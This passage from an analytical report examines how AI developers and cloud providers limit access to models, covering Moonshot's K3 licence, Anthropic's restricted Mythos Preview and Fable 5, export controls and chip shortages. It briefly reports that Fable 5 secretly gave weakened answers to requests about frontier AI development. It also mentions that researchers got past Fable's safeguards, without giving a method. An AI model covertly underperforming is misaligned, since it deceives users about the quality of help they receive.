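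The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud that resells models has already passed it. A company small enough to be exempt could still afford some hardware, although a user on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights, argued that none could. At the $4.76 an hour that Dugan gives, one chip costs about $41,700 a year. A host that earned just enough to cover its chip rental could run about 480 chips, or 60 copies of K3, before its revenue reached $20 million. A new company can therefore start hosting K3 without Moonshot's permission, but would need it to become a large host.

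### Who gets the money from K3

On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The critic on Hugging Face blamed the licence, arguing that providers had little freedom to compete on price because they had needed Moonshot's permission. This is plausible, because Moonshot can refuse an agreement to a host that plans to undercut it. But the hosts may have copied the official price on the first day because they did not yet know how cheaply they could run such a large model. Customers who thought $15 was too much could use a cheaper model from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

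In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their cloud revenue from K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Reuters' three unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage and might fail. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud providers.

At the launch price, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 of the $15 that a cloud charged for a million output tokens. The cloud would have to pay for chips, electricity and staff out of the other $10.50. Eight B300 chips serving programming agents all month could bring in about $64,000 at these prices. Moonshot would get up to $19,200 of that without buying the chips.

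Moonshot and Microsoft still disagreed about the split, access to data and how to audit token counts. Moonshot can count tokens on its own service, but on Microsoft's cloud it would have to trust Microsoft's records or find a way to check them.

The cloud providers could refuse these terms and sell other models. Microsoft could also offer K3 through the specialised host Fireworks, which already made the model available to customers on Microsoft's Foundry platform by 30 July, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports. In November Microsoft (2026) announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same platform at $2.30 for input and $11.50 for output, both 23% below K3's launch prices. Microsoft didn't disclose its terms with Moonshot, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the talks over K3 succeeded.

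Moonshot needed the hosts as well. It was so short of computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups when K3 attracted a rush of attention, according to Interconnected. Large companies mostly buy models through the major clouds, and some won't send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones.

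The main defence of the licence is that training is expensive. If Moonshot earns money only from its own service, other hosts can collect most of the revenue from a model they didn't pay to train. Another user in the Hugging Face discussion thought it natural for Moonshot to protect its work from very large companies. Korinek and Vipra's argument about price competition supports this defence, because hosts that push prices down to the cost of serving leave no money for the next training run. But the defence doesn't show that 30% is the right share, and customers may pay for it through higher prices.

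The need for a contract also gives the US government a new way to intervene. American officials have accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model and buying Nvidia chips illegally, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban companies from using weights they simply download, because the weights could count as information. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a business transaction, which the government could prohibit through sanctions or Commerce Department rules. Under the K2 licence, a host could serve the model without such a contract.

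Some hosts add their own restrictions. Databricks forbids its customers from using Kimi models or their outputs to build competing AI systems. The public K3 licence has no such rule, so someone who downloads the weights has more freedom than someone who uses the same model through Databricks.

### Mythos Preview for selected organisations

The developer of a closed model can exclude people more simply, by not giving them access. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

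The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix such flaws before attackers got similar models. It promised the participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

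When Anthropic later added partners, it looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small security company that didn't qualify couldn't get the model by offering to pay more, but it could use a weaker model or wait. OpenAI wasn't an obvious alternative, because it was preparing to release a similar model only to a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

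Some people outside the programme accepted the restriction. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison considered the security risks credible and extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that the focus on keeping models from bad actors concentrates power in a few companies and draws attention away from making computer systems more secure. The list of partners partly supports the worry about power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already own much of the world's AI computing capacity, got early use of a model that smaller cloud companies couldn't buy. But wider access would have given attackers more opportunities, and nobody can observe how many attacks the restriction prevented.

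In October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. More defenders can now use its strongest hacking models, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Fable 5 and the weaker substitute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Fable 5 differs mainly in having classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for misuse. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

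Anthropic included biology after testing its models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. The most capable ones did better than AI systems built specifically for work on proteins, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic included distillation because it worried that other developers would copy Fable's abilities and release them without safeguards. The distillation restriction also protects Anthropic's business, which makes it harder to judge than the others.

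At first, Fable could also give deliberately weakened answers, without notifying users, to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in a 319-page document.

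The researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening the help it gave others. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, but it did not promise to remove it.

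Howard's objection doesn't depend on how much traffic the policy affected, because a very small share of requests could include most of those from people trying to build a competing model. Heim's feedback loop may explain why this matters, since a company that can use stronger AI for research may improve its next model faster. An outside researcher could use another company's model or an open-weight one, but would get less help if Fable was the best available. The hidden version of the policy was worse because researchers couldn't tell when they needed to switch models.

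### Closed models on other companies' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds, but customers can't avoid Anthropic's rules by switching clouds. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would require all requests and answers to be kept for 30 days, including those on other companies' platforms. It said that it would use the data only for safety and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

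According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets a share of the revenue when Microsoft's cloud customers use its models but has no operational control over the chips that run them. A developer can therefore set the conditions for using a model, while the cloud decides how much of its own capacity to provide. A customer has to meet the developer's conditions and also get capacity from the cloud, so switching to a second cloud helps only if the first one is short of chips.

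Control at the training layer can quickly affect access on every cloud. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that access on its own services returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer.

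The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to PBS. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, so a company in the serving layer helped to trigger a limit on a trainer, though it acted through the government rather than by refusing to run the model.

Anthropic considered the problem minor. In its tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found, according to Amazon's report. If that is right, the order didn't keep those abilities from attackers. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

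Customers could use other models during the suspension, but no host could decide on its own to keep offering Fable. The government would find it much harder to withdraw Kimi K3, because people outside its reach already have copies.

### DeepSeek's shortage of servers

A trainer can also have a popular model but too few chips to meet demand. In early February 2025, about two weeks after releasing R1, DeepSeek stopped selling API credit because it was short of server capacity, though developers could still spend the credit they had. It resumed sales nearly three weeks later.

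Shortly before R1's release, Heim asked in his ChinaTalk interview whether Chinese companies would have enough chips to deploy models at scale. He also noted that new American export controls covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, which matters more for serving than for training. The US government could therefore make it harder for DeepSeek to expand its service even if it had enough chips to train a good model.

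But DeepSeek may have had a choice about how to use its chips. In late February, its service used about 2,200 chips at peak. Heim mentioned reports that the company had bought 20,000 older A100 chips before export controls tightened. If those reports were right and the chips still worked, DeepSeek could have had many more chips in research than in serving. However, the older chips may have been too inefficient at serving R1 for moving them from research to have easily ended the shortage.

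People who couldn't buy DeepSeek's service during the shortage could pay another host or run R1 themselves, because its weights were public. The shortage therefore probably reduced DeepSeek's income more than it reduced users' access to the model. Customers of a closed model would not have had those options.

### Usage limits in 2026

More money and chips didn't remove the problem for the leading American laboratories. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. It planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then charge subscribers separately for it. It intended to include Fable in those plans again once it had enough capacity.

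The government's order interrupted this plan after three days. When Fable returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it for another week. After that, they had to buy usage credits.

Anthropic controlled this capacity, although it rented most of the chips from others. It could refuse subscribers more use at their monthly price, but it kept selling Fable by the token. A company with a large budget could therefore keep working while someone on a fixed subscription had to pay more, use a weaker Claude model or go to a competitor. The limits fit Ord's prediction that inference scaling would favour customers who can pay for more computation. Anthropic may also have set them to earn more from popular work, so usage limits alone don't prove that a company has run out of chips.

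An earlier dispute over Mythos Preview shows that it can be hard to tell whether a shortage of computing capacity or something else limited access to a model. Anthropic wanted to give the model to about 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed the plan over both security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Some officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that new supply would take time to arrive, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

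Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company could have had fewer chips than OpenAI, as the officials believed, and still have had enough for 70 more customers. But it had a commercial interest in denying a shortage, and it was looking for much more capacity at the time.

### Renting a rival's data centre

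By 20 May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of the larger Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That would add about a quarter to the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on all its computing in 2025. If the whole amount paid for Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, almost three times the $2 used in earlier examples. The true hourly price is lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

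Anthropic could afford this because its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It had also signed large agreements with Amazon and Google in April and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Much of the capacity from Amazon and Google would come into use over several years, whereas Colossus 1 already existed.

xAI held what Anthropic needed and could have kept it for training its own Grok models. Anthropic would then have had to wait for new data centres, limit its customers more tightly or take chips away from research. xAI gave up one site but kept most of its computing ambitions, since it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The deal gives a competitor an important source of income from Anthropic's success. It may also give that competitor some leverage, depending on how long the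 lease lasts and how easily either side can end it.

xAI's decision to rent out its scarce chips is a weaker case of one company limiting another than DeepSeek's shortage. The high price seems to have mattered more than the rivalry, and few other companies could have paid it.

### Higher rents and startups that buy chips

The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause, because both were adding capacity so quickly. Trainers can therefore make serving more expensive for independent hosts by outbidding them for the same chips, without refusing them anything.

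A well-run host could absorb a 30% increase in rent. For DeepSeek's system, it would raise the cost of a million output tokens from 52 cents to about 67 cents, still far below R1's old list price. A host with half-empty machines or poor software would have a much smaller margin.

Paying higher rent did not get some hosts all the computing capacity they needed. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that lease capacity from clouds and resell it as a service. They were finding it harder to lease enough, and some had begun buying their own chips.

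The clouds could refuse to lease these startups more capacity, or could lease it to a larger customer instead. A startup that buys its own chips depends less on the clouds but needs much more money at the start. Amazon's data centre in Indiana cost about $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, including the buildings. At that rate, capacity equal to 1,000 H100s would cost about $50 million. A startup can spend less by putting its chips in someone else's building, but it still has to find power and a supplier willing to sell to it. It also bears the loss if demand falls or newer chips make its own uncompetitive.

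At $2 an hour, $50,000 rents one H100 around the clock for nearly three years. At $2.60, a 30% increase, it lasts about 2.2 years. Higher rents therefore make buying more attractive, though this comparison leaves out electricity, staff and interest. Startups with enough capital may emerge from the shortage less dependent on cloud providers, while others may have to stop growing.

### Permission and capacity

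Trainers could be more selective than chip owners. Anthropic could use classifiers to let Fable answer a user's question about tax law but send the same user's question about hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic also chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview without any filter on hacking. In the capacity shortages, chip owners seem to have cared mostly about how much customers would pay and for how long. Cloud providers can also refuse particular uses, but none of these shortages involved such a refusal.

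Money solved more of the problems caused by limited capacity than of those caused by developers' conditions. Anthropic rented a competitor's data centre, subscribers could buy more use of Fable, and some startups could buy chips. Moonshot's conditions were also partly financial, because a cloud could offer it a share of the revenue. But an organisation that didn't meet Anthropic's conditions for Mythos Preview couldn't buy access. Its best hope was for another developer to release a similar model, and GLM-5.3 came fairly close within about five months.

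Access to a model's weights helped customers when a trainer was short of chips, but only if another host had room. DeepSeek's users could switch to other hosts because it had published R1. If every host had been full, the weights would have been much less useful to anyone without their own servers. When Anthropic suspended Fable, spare chips at Amazon or Google did not help customers, because no customer had permission to use the model.

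These cases don't show which kind of limit is more common or does more harm, because news reports tend to cover large companies, public arguments and unusual deals. A startup that asks for 500 chips and gets none may close unnoticed, and a laboratory that decides not to sell a model may never tell anyone that it exists. A cloud company that wanted to hold back a competing trainer could offer a late delivery date or a high price without admitting its reason. None of these cases includes an openly hostile refusal, but that is weak evidence that such refusals don't happen.

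Several of the cases involve Anthropic, so they are not independent examples of how trainers behave. Its decisions in 2026 reflect its views on safety, its unusually fast growth and its relations with the US government. Another company with an equally capable model might have released it more widely or kept it entirely to itself.

Most of the cases of limited capacity come from a period when demand was growing faster than suppliers could install chips. If supply caught up, rental prices would fall and startups could lease machines more easily. Even then, Anthropic could still send hacking questions to a weaker model, and large hosts would still need Moonshot's agreement to sell K3.
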